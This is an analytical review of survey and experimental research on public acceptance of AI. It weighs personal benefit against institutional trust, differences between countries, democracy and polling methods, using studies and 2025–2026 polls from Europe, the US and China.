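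Belgian officials may have made that mistake. For *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest interviewed people from governments, their private partners and non-governmental organisations. Governments and their partners were generally optimistic that they could earn trust by making individual projects more trustworthy. People from non-governmental organisations paid little attention to a project's safeguards and judged it by what they already thought of AI in government.

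Kleizen and colleagues then tested the officials' optimism in two survey experiments. Everyone read about three government projects that used AI to spot potholes, find tax returns likely to be fraudulent, and follow crowds at events through their mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy and that it isn't always clear how AI reaches a decision. In the first experiment, some people also read that data lawyers would supervise the projects, that decisions would always be explainable, or that the government would limit which data it used. In the second, some read that trained civil servants would review every outcome before a final decision, that officials would check projects for discrimination, or that a tamper-proof record would show who had looked at the data.

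None of this changed trust or support much. The information on discrimination and data security may have had a small positive effect, but it was not robust. People's existing attitudes predicted their answers far better. Those who worried about privacy trusted and supported the projects less and were less willing to share data. People who reported discrimination also trusted and supported them less.

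The experiments show that a paragraph of official assurances does little to change people's minds. They don't show that general trust in government has a larger causal effect than safeguards. Kleizen and colleagues report trust in government as a predictor only of willingness to share data, where its effect was consistently positive, and researchers can't randomly assign either trust in government or worry about privacy.

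Several things could explain why these results differ from the British ones. The Belgian government was making promises about its own projects, and people who distrust the government have little reason to believe them. Wuttke and colleagues asked people to imagine a country where the problems already existed, so participants didn't have to decide whether to believe a promise. People may also assume that a tax office follows the law and that somebody checks the computer's work, in which case hearing that these safeguards exist would affect them less than hearing that they are missing. For example, if Lotte already assumes that an auditor will look at her return before accusing her, a promise to do so gives her no new reason to approve.

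It is less clear why safeguards worked in Finland but not in Belgium. The Finnish experiment concerned decisions about children and families, where people may see more easily why human judgement matters than in a project about potholes. It also measured perceived legitimacy rather than support.

Human involvement does not always make a difference. In *Algorithmic decision-making in public e-services*, Bruder, Helmig and Sievert (2024) asked 1,214 Germans to choose between online public services of different quality. Some people got their decision from an algorithm and others from a human official. The researchers expected this to affect which services people preferred and how legitimate they considered the responsible organisation, but they found no systematic difference in either. The public may not object to an algorithm as such in an online service that they know mainly by its quality.

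A British conjoint experiment found a mixture of the two patterns. *Citizens’ acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) varied features of the system that processed applications for visas and parking permits. Human involvement increased acceptance and perceived fairness, according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*. But people were willing to do without heavy human supervision if the technology worked. This willingness resembles the German choices between burglary algorithms, where people also compared systems side by side.

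Safeguards seem to matter least for tools that people can decline to use. In vignette experiments in Estonia, *When citizens meet the chatbot* found that people who considered government chatbots useful, or who trusted technology, were more likely to say they would use one, while trust in government and explainability made no difference. Someone who gets a poor answer about opening hours can call the office instead, but a family in a child protection case can't avoid the tool that way.

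### Varying who runs the system

An experiment that changes the institution but keeps the technology the same comes closest to testing the institutional trust view. *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment with 4,200 American adults. Participants read about an AI tool that belonged either to their local sheriff's office or to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the national police agency. The researchers also varied whether the tool predicted crime among the public or reviewed cases to detect misconduct by officers, and whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use it properly.

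People were clearly more supportive of the tool when the local sheriff's office ran it. They also had more trust that the office would use it responsibly, and were more willing to pay higher taxes for it and to share personal data to make it more accurate. Because people were randomly assigned an agency to read about, a general liking for AI can't explain the difference. Who runs a system therefore affects whether people accept it, even when the technology is the same.

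Whether trust produces that effect is less certain. Schiff and colleagues expected people to favour the sheriff because local officials know the community and have closer ties to it. But people might also favour the sheriff for the personal benefit, if they expect a local tool to prevent burglaries on their own street and an FBI tool to help people far away. The experiment measured both support and trust in the agency's use of the tool as outcomes, so trust may have raised support, or people may simply have given similar answers to similar questions.

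Whether the tool was meant to monitor the police or predict crime made no overall difference to support. There were signs that Democrats leaned towards monitoring the police and Republicans towards predicting crime, and some evidence that Black Americans were less supportive of predictive policing. An average across all respondents may hide opposite reactions, because one group can expect a tool to protect them while another expects the same tool to put them under suspicion.

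The agency's capacity had no detectable effect, which the trust view does not easily explain. If people judge an AI system by the competence of the agency that runs it, they should be less willing to accept it from one that lacks the staff and skills to use it. Perhaps the information was too brief to change anyone's opinion of the sheriff or the FBI. Or people may trust a familiar agency for reasons unrelated to its skill with AI, such as having once got help from a deputy after a break-in. Their trust would then predict acceptance but be a poor guide to whether the agency can run the system well.

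## Whether benefit to oneself carries over to approval of AI in society

Public opinion of AI is still wary in several rich countries, even though use has grown. If people accepted AI mainly because it helped them, approval should have grown too. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, though Pew has since changed the question slightly. In the United Kingdom, DSIT's official *Public Engagement Survey* for 2025/26 found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons were using AI every week by October 2026. The share of Americans who believe that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, almost back to its 2023 level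 of 40% (Gallup, 2026).

In the Pew figures, many people who benefit from chatbots don't expect AI to benefit society. Among American adults, 49% use chatbots, but only 16% expect AI to have a positive impact on society over the next 20 years. So at least 33% of adults, or two-thirds of chatbot users, use chatbots without expecting AI to be good for society. 30% of adults say that chatbots help their productivity, so at least 14% get this benefit and still don't expect society to gain. Many of them may be undecided rather than hostile, since 31% of adults expect the good and the bad to be equal.

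### What Americans expected in autumn 2026

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. In February, Gottfried and colleagues had found that almost the same share, 63%, said AI was advancing too quickly.

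Wanting AI development to slow down is different from rejecting AI, since someone could want this and still accept every use of AI she has encountered so far. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

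Questions about whether AI does good or harm come closer to measuring acceptance, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and 53% expected more harm. In an October poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), ABC News asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57% said bad. Earlier in the year, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next decade, and YouGov (2026) asked about its effects on society. The last column of the table leaves out everyone who gave a middle answer or no answer.

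| Poll in 2026 | Effect on | Negative | Positive | Negative among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | The respondent | 31% | 23% | 57% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Day-to-day life | 53% | 34% | 61% |
| ABC News poll in Political Wire, October | Society | 57% | 42% | 58% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Society | 40% | 16% | 71% |
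| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February and March | The United States | 42% | 17% | 71% |
| YouGov, March | Society | 47% | 16% | 75% |

Pew offered the same answer options when it asked people about AI's effect on society and on themselves, and people were clearly more negative about society. But a comparison of the ABC News and Quinnipiac questions, which offered no middle answer, shows no such gap. Perhaps many people are only mildly positive about AI's effect on society and choose "equally good and bad" when they can.

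Trends also depend on the question. Quinnipiac's figures have hardly moved since March, when 55% expected more harm and 34% expected more good. YouGov has repeatedly asked, "Do you think that the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society will be...?" The share answering "very positive" or "somewhat positive" was 32% in August 2025 (YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)), 26% in January 2026 (YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026)) and 31% in April 2026 (YouGov (2026)), with no clear trend.

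Opinion has worsened on other questions. By September, YouGov had titled another poll report *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of random samples and found more negative than positive answers in each. In one of them, Pew's June 2026 survey, people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by over five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

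### Judging by one's own life and judging by society

Political scientists have long asked a similar question about elections, which is whether voters punish a government when their own finances get worse (pocketbook voting) or when they think the national economy is getting worse (sociotropic voting). Around 1980, Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found that people's views of the national economy predicted their votes much better than their personal finances did.

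One likely reason is that a person's income depends on many things no government controls, such as a promotion or an illness, so a pay rise is weak evidence of how well the government is running the country. Similarly, a chatbot that saves Lotte an hour a week gives her little basis for judging whether the police should scan faces in the street. She may also judge AI by its effects on society out of self-interest, because she has to live in that society.

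The distinction also explains how people can use AI and disapprove of its spread without contradicting themselves. An employee may use a chatbot because she would otherwise fall behind colleagues who use one, yet prefer an office where nobody did. Her use shows that AI is worth having when everyone else has it, but not that its spread is a good thing.

Several polls are consistent with this pattern. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 41% of Americans surveyed in August 2025 said that AI had been good for the convenience of daily life, but only 24% said it had been good for American society in general. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found that people in nine countries were most positive about AI's effects on healthcare and everyday tasks at work and in leisure. They were typically most negative about its effects on jobs,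 the news media and older people. People can judge AI's effect on everyday tasks from their own experience, but few can directly observe its effect on the news.

The April poll is an exception. YouGov found that 31% of respondents expected positive effects on society and 31% expected them on their own lives. The two groups may not be the same people, but the equal shares suggest the gap may not be a fixed feature of public opinion.

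Party differences also suggest that people judge AI by more than its effect on their own lives. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Democrats seem unlikely to benefit so much less from AI in daily life, so the difference probably reflects views about companies, jobs and the government in power.

These percentages don't show which judgement determines whether a person approves. Showing that would take a regression that includes both judgements and trust in the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. The American survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured both judgements but not trust.

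Even a regression that controls for perceived societal benefit could understate the effect of personal benefit. Someone who finds AI useful may conclude that it is useful to others as well. Personal benefit would then raise approval through perceived societal benefit, and its own coefficient would be small.

### Whether using AI makes people approve of it

People who use AI are more positive about it. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) reports a survey of 3,727 British adults by the polling company Ipsos for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants faster adoption of AI. Among people in work, 56% of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week.

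In a regression that held age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity constant, Gilbert and Zandermann found that weekly users were still 20% more likely than others to see AI as an opportunity for society. People who named a lack of trust in AI content as a barrier to using AI were 13% less likely to see it that way. These figures concern perceived societal benefit rather than approval, and trust in AI systems rather than in institutions.

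This result may arise because people use AI, find that it helps, and come to think well of it, or because people who already think well of AI are the ones who try it. Gilbert and Zandermann accept that the relationship may be circular, but still recommend wider use and training to improve attitudes. That advice works only if use itself accounts for a good part of the difference in attitudes.

The growth in use provides a rough check. In March 2026, about 60% of Americans who had never used AI expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of everyone, according to YouGov. A month earlier YouGov (2026) had found that 63% of Americans had used AI. If that share still held in March, the figure for users was about

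(47 − .37 × 60) / .63 = 39%

so users and non-users were about 21 points apart. The share of Americans using chatbots rose by 16 percentage points between 2024 and 2026. If use caused the entire gap, that rise should have made the public less negative by

.16 × 21 = 3.4 points

or by 4.8 points with the larger British gap of 30. Instead, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose by 8 points in a single year.

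Something other than use must therefore have pushed opinion down. Use may still have improved opinion, since a larger decline could easily hide a gain of three to five points. But the calculation shows that wider use alone would have changed public opinion only slightly, even on the most favourable assumption about its effect.

Differences between age groups also give reason to doubt that use brings approval. American adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT (57% and 28%). Yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to have a negative impact on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over, and the younger group is also more likely to expect a negative impact on themselves. In the British poll, however, the young were the most positive. If use does raise approval, other influences on young Americans outweigh that effect.

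Worry doesn't seem to stop people from using AI. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* reports that 38% of British adults are very concerned about people becoming dependent on AI. Of these, 68% use AI tools at least occasionally, about the same share as in the whole population, and 21% use them daily. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, says that concern is growing and that even the heaviest users are ambivalent.

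Comparing users in one year with users in another wouldn't show whether personal benefit makes people more favorable to AI in society, because the group of users keeps changing. If the next people to start using AI are more negative than current users but less negative than the remaining non-users, the average opinion in both groups will get worse when they start, even if nobody changes their mind. Researchers would learn more by giving a random half of a sample free access to an AI tool and training, then asking everyone months later about AI in policing or welfare as well as about the tool itself.

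### When people can refuse

Gilbert and Zandermann suggest that usefulness and ease of use matter more for AI that people choose to use, while institutional trust, fairness and a sense of control matter more for AI that others use on them. This is plausible, since someone who can stop using a bad tool has less need to trust its maker, but their poll doesn't test it.

The best data for comparing uses of AI come from *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey by two British research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In late 2024, they asked 3,513 people across the United Kingdom how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI. They included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, then weighted the answers to match the population. The table adds a judgement about whether people can refuse each use, which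 the survey did not ask about.

| Use of AI | Can the person affected refuse? | See it as beneficial | Are concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | Yes | 63% | 47% |
| Mental health chatbots | Usually | 36% | 63% |
| Driverless cars | As a passenger, but not as a pedestrian | 45% | 75% |
| Robotic care assistants | Sometimes | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare | No | 47% | 59% |
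| Facial recognition in policing | No | 91% | 39% |

The purpose of an AI use seems to affect people's opinion of it more than whether they can refuse it. People see the most benefit in facial recognition, which they can't decline when they walk past a police camera, and the least in mental health chatbots, which few people have to use. The researchers calculated a net benefit score by subtracting each person's concern about a use from the benefit they saw in it. Detecting cancer risk from a scan scored highest at 1.34, followed by facial recognition at 1.17 and general-purpose chatbots at 0.38, while mental health chatbots scored −0.56.

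Freedom to refuse could still affect *why* people accept a use. For tools people choose, the evidence suggests that personal benefit best predicts use. That evidence ranges from Davis's office workers to the Estonian experiments on government chatbots, where usefulness mattered but trust in government did not. Use doesn't seem to require trust in the provider. Quinnipiac found that only 24% of Americans have some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. If Pew's figure of 49% for chatbot use still held, at least half of users lacked that trust.

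People who accept AI as a tool may still object to AI that makes decisions about people. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 67% had used chatbots to search for answers or were open to doing so, and 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, so at least 30% must have given both answers (67 + 63 − 100). YouGov found a similar contrast in December 2025, when 34% of British adults said they used AI frequently but only 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions.

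### When refusing is costly: businesses and employers

A customer who dislikes a bank's AI can change banks, and an employee can look for another job, though either change has drawbacks. In *Support for Businesses’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Tam, Kim and Gong (2025) studied customers, surveying 420 Australian consumers in September 2024. They measured trust with statements including one that businesses are responsible and reliable in their use of AI, and approval with 13 statements about what businesses should use AI for. Their path model placed perceived benefit between trust and approval.

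Trust raised perceived benefit by .715. Benefit raised approval by .760 directly, and also raised favourable attitudes to businesses that use AI by .955, which in turn raised approval by .112. The total effects on approval are therefore

benefit: .760 + .955 × .112 = .87

trust: .715 × .87 = .62

so benefit comes out ahead. But the model guarantees this order. It contains no direct path from trust to approval, so trust can act only through benefit, and its total effect is benefit's effect multiplied by .715. As long as that path is below 1, trust can't win. Tam and colleagues show that the data are compatible with a chain from trust to benefit to approval, but their model doesn't test which of the two predicts approval better.

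The benefit scale also can't show whose benefit matters, because it combines statements about "my health and well-being" with statements about "people's productivity". Some of these statements overlap with approval, since someone who agrees that AI products can increase people's productivity has nearly agreed that businesses should use AI for that purpose.

Approval of AI may depend partly on who benefits. On a five-point scale, people agreed most that businesses should use AI to reduce waste (3.72), and less that they should use it to maximise profits (3.32) or to gather customers' data to improve services (3.20). Reducing waste benefits others besides the business, which could explain its higher approval, but people may also like some of these aims better than others, with or without AI.

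Approval also had no significant link with people's intention to buy or spend more at businesses that use AI. Attitudes to buying from such businesses predicted that intention much better (.576). Even when people can choose another business, their purchases are therefore a poor guide to what they approve of.

In the poll for the Tony Blair Institute, 40% of British adults were comfortable with AI that personalises training at work, but only 17% with AI that monitors workers' performance. Personal benefit looks like a good explanation for this gap, because employees gain from personalised training, while monitoring mostly benefits their employer.

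It can't be the whole explanation, though, because only about half of the people in the poll had a job. Even if everyone who was comfortable with monitoring was out of work, about two-thirds of those without a job would still have been uncomfortable with it, although no employer could monitor them. They must have been thinking of other people, or of a job they once had or hoped to get. The poll did not ask whether people trusted their employer, so we can't tell from it whether they would accept monitoring from a manager they consider fair, as the institutional trust view predicts.

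### When people cannot refuse: policing and welfare

To judge AI in public services by what it has done for them, people need to know when they have encountered it. Only 18% of the British public had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, yet 47% called this use beneficial and 59% found it concerning. Most people in each group must have formed their opinion when asked, from the description or from what they already thought of AI and the welfare system.

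People's own circumstances still seem to matter. People on low incomes, who are more likely to depend on welfare, had lower net benefit scores for most of the eight uses, even after controlling for age, sex, education, digital skills and ethnicity. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that they may worry about access, fairness and bias in decisions about welfare or loans. But their low scores for most uses, including some unrelated to money, suggest a broader doubt about who gains from new technology.

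Ethnic differences provide a stronger test of whether a good opinion of one kind of AI carries over to another. Black and Asian respondents were more likely than the public to see general-purpose chatbots, which people can choose to use, as beneficial (80% of each group, compared with 63%). But they were also more likely to be concerned about AI that the state might use on them. Facial recognition in policing concerned 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the public. AI in welfare concerned 71% of Black respondents, compared with 59% of the public.

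A general liking for AI can't explain this pattern, because it would have made the same groups more positive about both. Distrust of the police can explain it, and so can expected personal harm, since facial recognition systems have made more errors with darker-skinned people. The 57% figure, based on 198 Black respondents, has a margin of error of roughly seven points, so the difference from the public is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Black respondents' net benefit scores were not statistically significantly lower once the regressions controlled for other characteristics.

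The regressions also include a belief close to a societal judgement, that technology makes society better. People who held it saw more net benefit in all eight uses, whereas the role of age, education and ethnicity varied by use. This fits the sociotropic view, but general enthusiasm for technology would produce the same result. The researchers did not include trust in the police, the welfare office or any other deployer as a predictor, so their results can't show whether such trust would have explained the differences between groups or predicted net benefit better than the belief that technology makes society better.

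For government offices, the best comparison is still the British and Japanese study by Pickering and colleagues, in which societal benefit, or at least benefit to somebody, predicted support best. For policing, Wenzelburger and colleagues found that neither trust in the relevant institutions nor the personal importance of security was clearly the better predictor. Neither study measured trust in the institutions' use of AI.

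The largest reported change was also in welfare, and a model based only on perceived benefit would not have predicted it. Between the winter of 2022/23 and late 2024, the share of people who saw AI in welfare decisions as beneficial stayed roughly the same, while the share who were concerned about it rose from 44% to 59%. The first sample left out Northern Ireland, but that is unlikely to account for a rise of 15 points.

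## Why acceptance differs between countries

At the end of 2024, 79% of Nigerians were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 25% of Finns. Most direct comparisons of personal benefit and institutional trust come from rich countries, where acceptance is lower. If either factor explains why some people accept AI and others don't, it might also explain why countries differ.

### The gap between emerging and advanced economies

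Gillespie and colleagues used the International Monetary Fund's classification to divide their 47 countries into 17 emerging economies, such as India, Brazil and Nigeria, and 30 advanced ones.

| Share of people who | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Accept AI at least moderately | 84% | 65% |
| Are willing to trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
| Expect benefits from AI | 90% | 79% |
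| Have experienced or observed benefits | 82% | 65% |
| Worry about the risks of AI | 78% | 79% |
| Consider current laws and safeguards adequate | 55% | 37% |
| Have at least moderate confidence in big technology companies' use of AI | 84% | 64% |
| Have at least moderate confidence in their government's use of AI | 65% | 58% |

People in emerging economies worry about the risks of AI as much as people elsewhere, so unawareness of its dangers doesn't explain their greater acceptance. They are more likely to have experienced or seen job losses due to AI (46%, compared with 34%). Their acceptance is also less likely to come from a habit of choosing high numbers on every scale, since that habit would have raised their answers about risk too.

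Confidence in technology companies differs much more between emerging and advanced economies than confidence in government does. Confidence in government also varies widely within each group. Most people in China, India and Saudi Arabia have at least moderate confidence in their government's use of AI, as do most people in Norway and Singapore. In Argentina, Colombia, Hungary and Romania, all emerging economies, at least half have low confidence.

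### Larger gains or more confidence in institutions

The benefit view attributes the gap to differences in how much people gain from AI. A program that reads medical scans saves some time in a Finnish hospital full of specialists, but it may be the only expert help in a rural clinic with no specialists. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI offers people in emerging economies larger relative gains and opportunities, which motivates them to trust and use it. Among people with experience of the kind of AI they were asked about, 84% in emerging economies had seen it improve outcomes for people, compared with 64% in advanced economies.

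On the institutional trust view, people in emerging economies accept AI more because they have more confidence in the companies that make it and the laws that govern it. Country averages published by Gillespie and colleagues can be used to compare this explanation with the personal benefit one. People in China and Portugal expect the same benefit on average (3.7 out of 5), but the Chinese rate current safeguards higher (5.2 out of 7, compared with 3.7) and accept AI more (3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.9). Chileans and Austrians both rate safeguards at 4.0, but Chileans expect more benefit (3.9, compared with 3.2) and accept AI slightly more (3.2, compared with 2.9).

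Across all 47 countries, average acceptance correlates .93 with the rating of safeguards and .85 with expected benefits. A regression on the country averages with both predictors gives standardised coefficients of .66 for safeguards and .36 for benefits, so the belief that safeguards are adequate better predicts a country's acceptance of AI.

It is less clear that this belief measures trust in institutions. As in the path model, it overlaps with acceptance, because one of the four statements behind the rating is that there are enough safeguards to make the respondent comfortable with the use of AI. Also, 83% of people don't know of any law, regulation or government policy that applies to AI in their country. Even in China, where awareness is highest, only 49% know of one. Most people who call the laws adequate are therefore not judging the laws themselves, and may be judging their government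 or AI in general.

In the path model of the same survey, living in an emerging economy has almost no direct effect on acceptance once individual attitudes are taken into account (standardised coefficient of at most .03). A Nigerian and a Finn who expect the same benefits from AI and have the same confidence in institutions, knowledge of AI and trust in AI systems would accept AI to about the same degree.

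The gap between the two groups of countries therefore runs almost entirely through these attitudes. A rough calculation suggests how much each contributes. If answers follow a bell curve, the shares of people who expect benefits (90% and 79%) imply that the two groups differ by about 0.48 standard deviations. The corresponding differences are about 0.37 for the institutional questions, 0.52 for knowledge of AI and 0.61 for acceptance. Multiplying each by its total effect in the path model gives

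benefits: 0.48 × .32 = .15

institutions: 0.37 × .44 = .16

knowledge of AI: 0.52 × .17 = .09

so expected benefits and institutional trust each account for about a quarter of the gap in acceptance, and knowledge for somewhat less. About a third remains. The path model leaves much less unexplained, probably because it removes noise from the answers, which makes the differences in attitudes larger.

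Where people live may still affect their acceptance of AI by shaping their attitudes. Someone who grew up in Nigeria might expect more from AI, and trust the companies that make it more, than if they had grown up in Finland. In the model, their acceptance would then be attributed to those attitudes rather than to their country. The model shows which attitudes go with the gap between countries, but not why those attitudes are more common in Nigeria than in Finland.

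### Less democratic institutions

One possible reason is political. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, a working paper from Hungary, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) combined the country averages from the 47-country survey with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The index scores countries from 0 to 10 on 60 indicators, covering areas including elections, civil liberties and how well the government functions.

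Average acceptance of AI is 0.51 points higher on the five-point scale in emerging economies than in advanced ones. Acceptance is 0.13 points lower for each additional point on the democracy score. When Kiss and Rosa-García add this score to the regression, the gap between emerging and advanced economies shrinks to 0.34 points, so democracy accounts for about a third of it. The same adjustment shrinks the gap in trust in AI systems by 45%.

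Three theories could explain why people whose governments rarely explain decisions may also accept AI that doesn't explain its own. They may have grown used to not being given reasons and stopped expecting them from machines as well. If a tax office had never explained its audits, for example, an algorithm that couldn't explain them would change little for taxpayers. People may also have learned to defer to authority. Or they may defend the system they live under, and come to tolerate opaque computers as they tolerate opaque officials.

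The association remained when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, so a few authoritarian countries alone don't produce it. It was similar when they used two other measures of democracy or democracy scores from 2017. The older scores matter because Chu and colleagues, whom Kiss and Rosa-García cite, have argued that AI may itself weaken democracy, and scores from before the AI boom can't reflect that effect.

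With only 47 countries, though, democracy's effect is hard to separate from those of other national characteristics that accompany it. The fullest version of the main regression uses 11 predictors, including income per person, education and knowledge of AI, which leaves about four countries for each predictor. In that version, democracy's coefficient for acceptance falls to −0.05 but remains statistically significant, while its coefficient for trust in AI systems is no longer significant. On its own, the division into emerging and advanced economies explains slightly more of the variance in acceptance (53%) than the democracy score does (49%). Kiss and Rosa-García warn that their results are correlations between countries and do not show causes.

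They also did not measure deference, or whether people had got used to unexplained decisions, so some other difference between more and less democratic countries could explain the result. They did not include expected benefits or confidence in institutions either. The democracy explanation may therefore be compatible with the institutional one, since people who defer to authority may express that deference by reporting confidence in institutions.

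Individual countries also fit the theory poorly. Norway is among the most democratic countries, but its average acceptance of 3.3 is higher than that of Argentina, Chile or Colombia. Opinion can also change much faster than political systems usually do. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the share of Brazilians who thought the benefits of AI outweigh its risks fell from 71% in 2022 to 44% in 2024, and the share of Indians fell from 72% to 55%. A country's political system might still affect its usual level of acceptance, but something else must have caused these falls.

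### Who answers online surveys

Part of the gap between countries may come from who was surveyed. Gillespie and colleagues recruited people from online panels, and 87% of their Indian respondents, 78% of the Nigerians and 76% of the Chinese had a university degree, far higher shares than in those countries' populations. Online respondents in emerging economies also tend to be younger, wealthier and more urban than the general population. Since graduates and people with high incomes accept AI more, such samples make a country's acceptance of AI look higher than it is.

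The differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. This adjustment compares, for example, Indian graduates with Finnish graduates, which is fairer than comparing the raw samples. But it can't show what people who have never joined an online panel, such as some Indian farmers, think of AI.

Rice and Wu analysed a telephone survey from the winter of 2019–20 that did not require respondents to be online. Among those who called AI either good or bad for society, 85% of Indians said good, the highest share in any of the 20 economies. Indian enthusiasm is therefore not just a product of online panels. But the other emerging economies were not especially positive. The share was 63% in Russia, 55% in Brazil, and 54% in both Malaysia and Poland. It averaged 62% across the five emerging economies, compared with 65% across the fifteen advanced ones.

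In this survey, emerging economies as a group did not view AI more favourably. The five most positive places were all in Asia, and four of them (Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) were rich. Some countries have since changed places. In Japan, 78% called AI good for society in 2019–20, but in the 47-country survey five years later, average acceptance was relatively low in Japan and relatively high in Brazil.

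The difference has at least three possible explanations. The telephone survey reached different people, asked about society rather than acceptance, and took place almost three years before the release of ChatGPT. Nobody has asked the same question with the same method in both periods, so we can't tell how much each explanation matters. Until someone does, the gap between emerging and advanced economies is best seen as a finding about online respondents at the end of 2024, and the gap may be recent.

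### Why countries can mislead about people

Even large differences between countries explain little of the disagreement within them. Rice and Wu found that the economy people lived in explained only 5% to 7% of the variance in their opinion of AI, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same economy.

When each of the 20 economies was analysed separately, people with more trust in institutions were more likely to call AI good in all of them. The association was statistically significant in 17, but not in India, Taiwan or South Korea, three of the four places where people liked AI most. Each extra point on the four-point trust scale raised the odds of a favourable opinion by an average of 75%, but few people differ by a full point. For a person with an even chance of calling AI good, a rise of one standard deviation in trust would increase that chance to about 58%. The association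 is small, but it appears in countries with very different political systems and income levels.

A correlation between country averages can be quite different from the correlations within countries. Suppose four people in each of three countries rate their trust in government and their acceptance of AI from 1 to 9.

| Country | Trust of the four people | Acceptance of the same four | Average trust and acceptance |
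|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 3 and 3 |
| B | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 4, 6, 4, 6 | 5 and 5 |
| C | 6, 6, 8, 8 | 6, 8, 6, 8 | 7 and 7 |

Average trust and average acceptance of AI have a correlation of 1 across the countries. But within each country the correlation is 0, so people with high trust accept AI no more than people with low trust do. Perhaps country C has a fast-growing economy, which makes people content with their government and hopeful about new technology. In that case, raising trust in country A's government would not raise acceptance of AI there.

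In the OECD's survey, people who trusted their government more tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with higher trust in government were not reliably more optimistic.

Putting all twelve people into one analysis gives a correlation of .73, which comes entirely from the differences between the countries. The pooled path model could have the same flaw, but only as far as the differences between countries allow. In the invented example, they make up 73% of the variation in both trust and acceptance. If they made up a tenth of the variation in each, they could add at most

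√(.10 × .10) = .10

to the pooled correlation. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of .64 between individual acceptance and the belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate. With between-country shares of about that size, most of the .64 must come from differences between people in the same country. The correlation of .93 between country averages, on the other hand, can't tell us whether Lotte would accept the audit system more if she trusted the tax office more.

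### Trust, risk and candour in China

China is a good place to test the idea that people in less democratic countries accept AI out of deference, because acceptance there is among the highest in the world. Ding and colleagues analysed a survey in which interviewers visited people at home in all 31 provinces of mainland China and obtained 10,294 valid responses. Home visits reach people whom online panels miss, and 38% of the 6,617 respondents in the main analysis lived in rural areas.

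These respondents accepted some uses of AI more than others. On a seven-point scale, acceptance in the full sample ranged from 5.66 for household robots to 3.96 for virtual companions. In the main analysis, respondents rated the risks of AI (4.50) almost as high as its benefits (4.97).

People with more trust were generally no less aware of those risks. Those who were more ready to trust automated technology saw slightly more risk (a standardised coefficient of .07), and believing that the technology is competent or honest had no clear link to perceived risk. Only the belief that it means well went with lower perceived risk (−.20). Ding and colleagues call this combination of openness and caution "vigilant trust".

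This finding counts against the idea that people in China accept AI because they don't think about its dangers. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they defer to the authorities, because the survey measured trust in machines rather than in the authorities. Someone could see the risks of facial recognition and still think the government should decide.

Respondents may also not have been entirely candid. A state research academy led the survey with government approval, and interviewers questioned people in their homes, so some may have hesitated to criticise a technology that the government promotes. They would probably be even more careful when asked about the government itself, including on an anonymous online form if they doubted its anonymity.

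If people in authoritarian countries overstate both their confidence in government and their acceptance of AI, the averages for both will be too high there. Trust and acceptance will then correlate across countries, and acceptance will appear to fall as democracy rises, even if neither trust nor democracy affects what people really think of AI. Within such a country, overstated confidence may instead make trust look like a poor predictor of acceptance, because when nearly everyone reports high confidence, the answers don't distinguish people who trust the government from people who don't.

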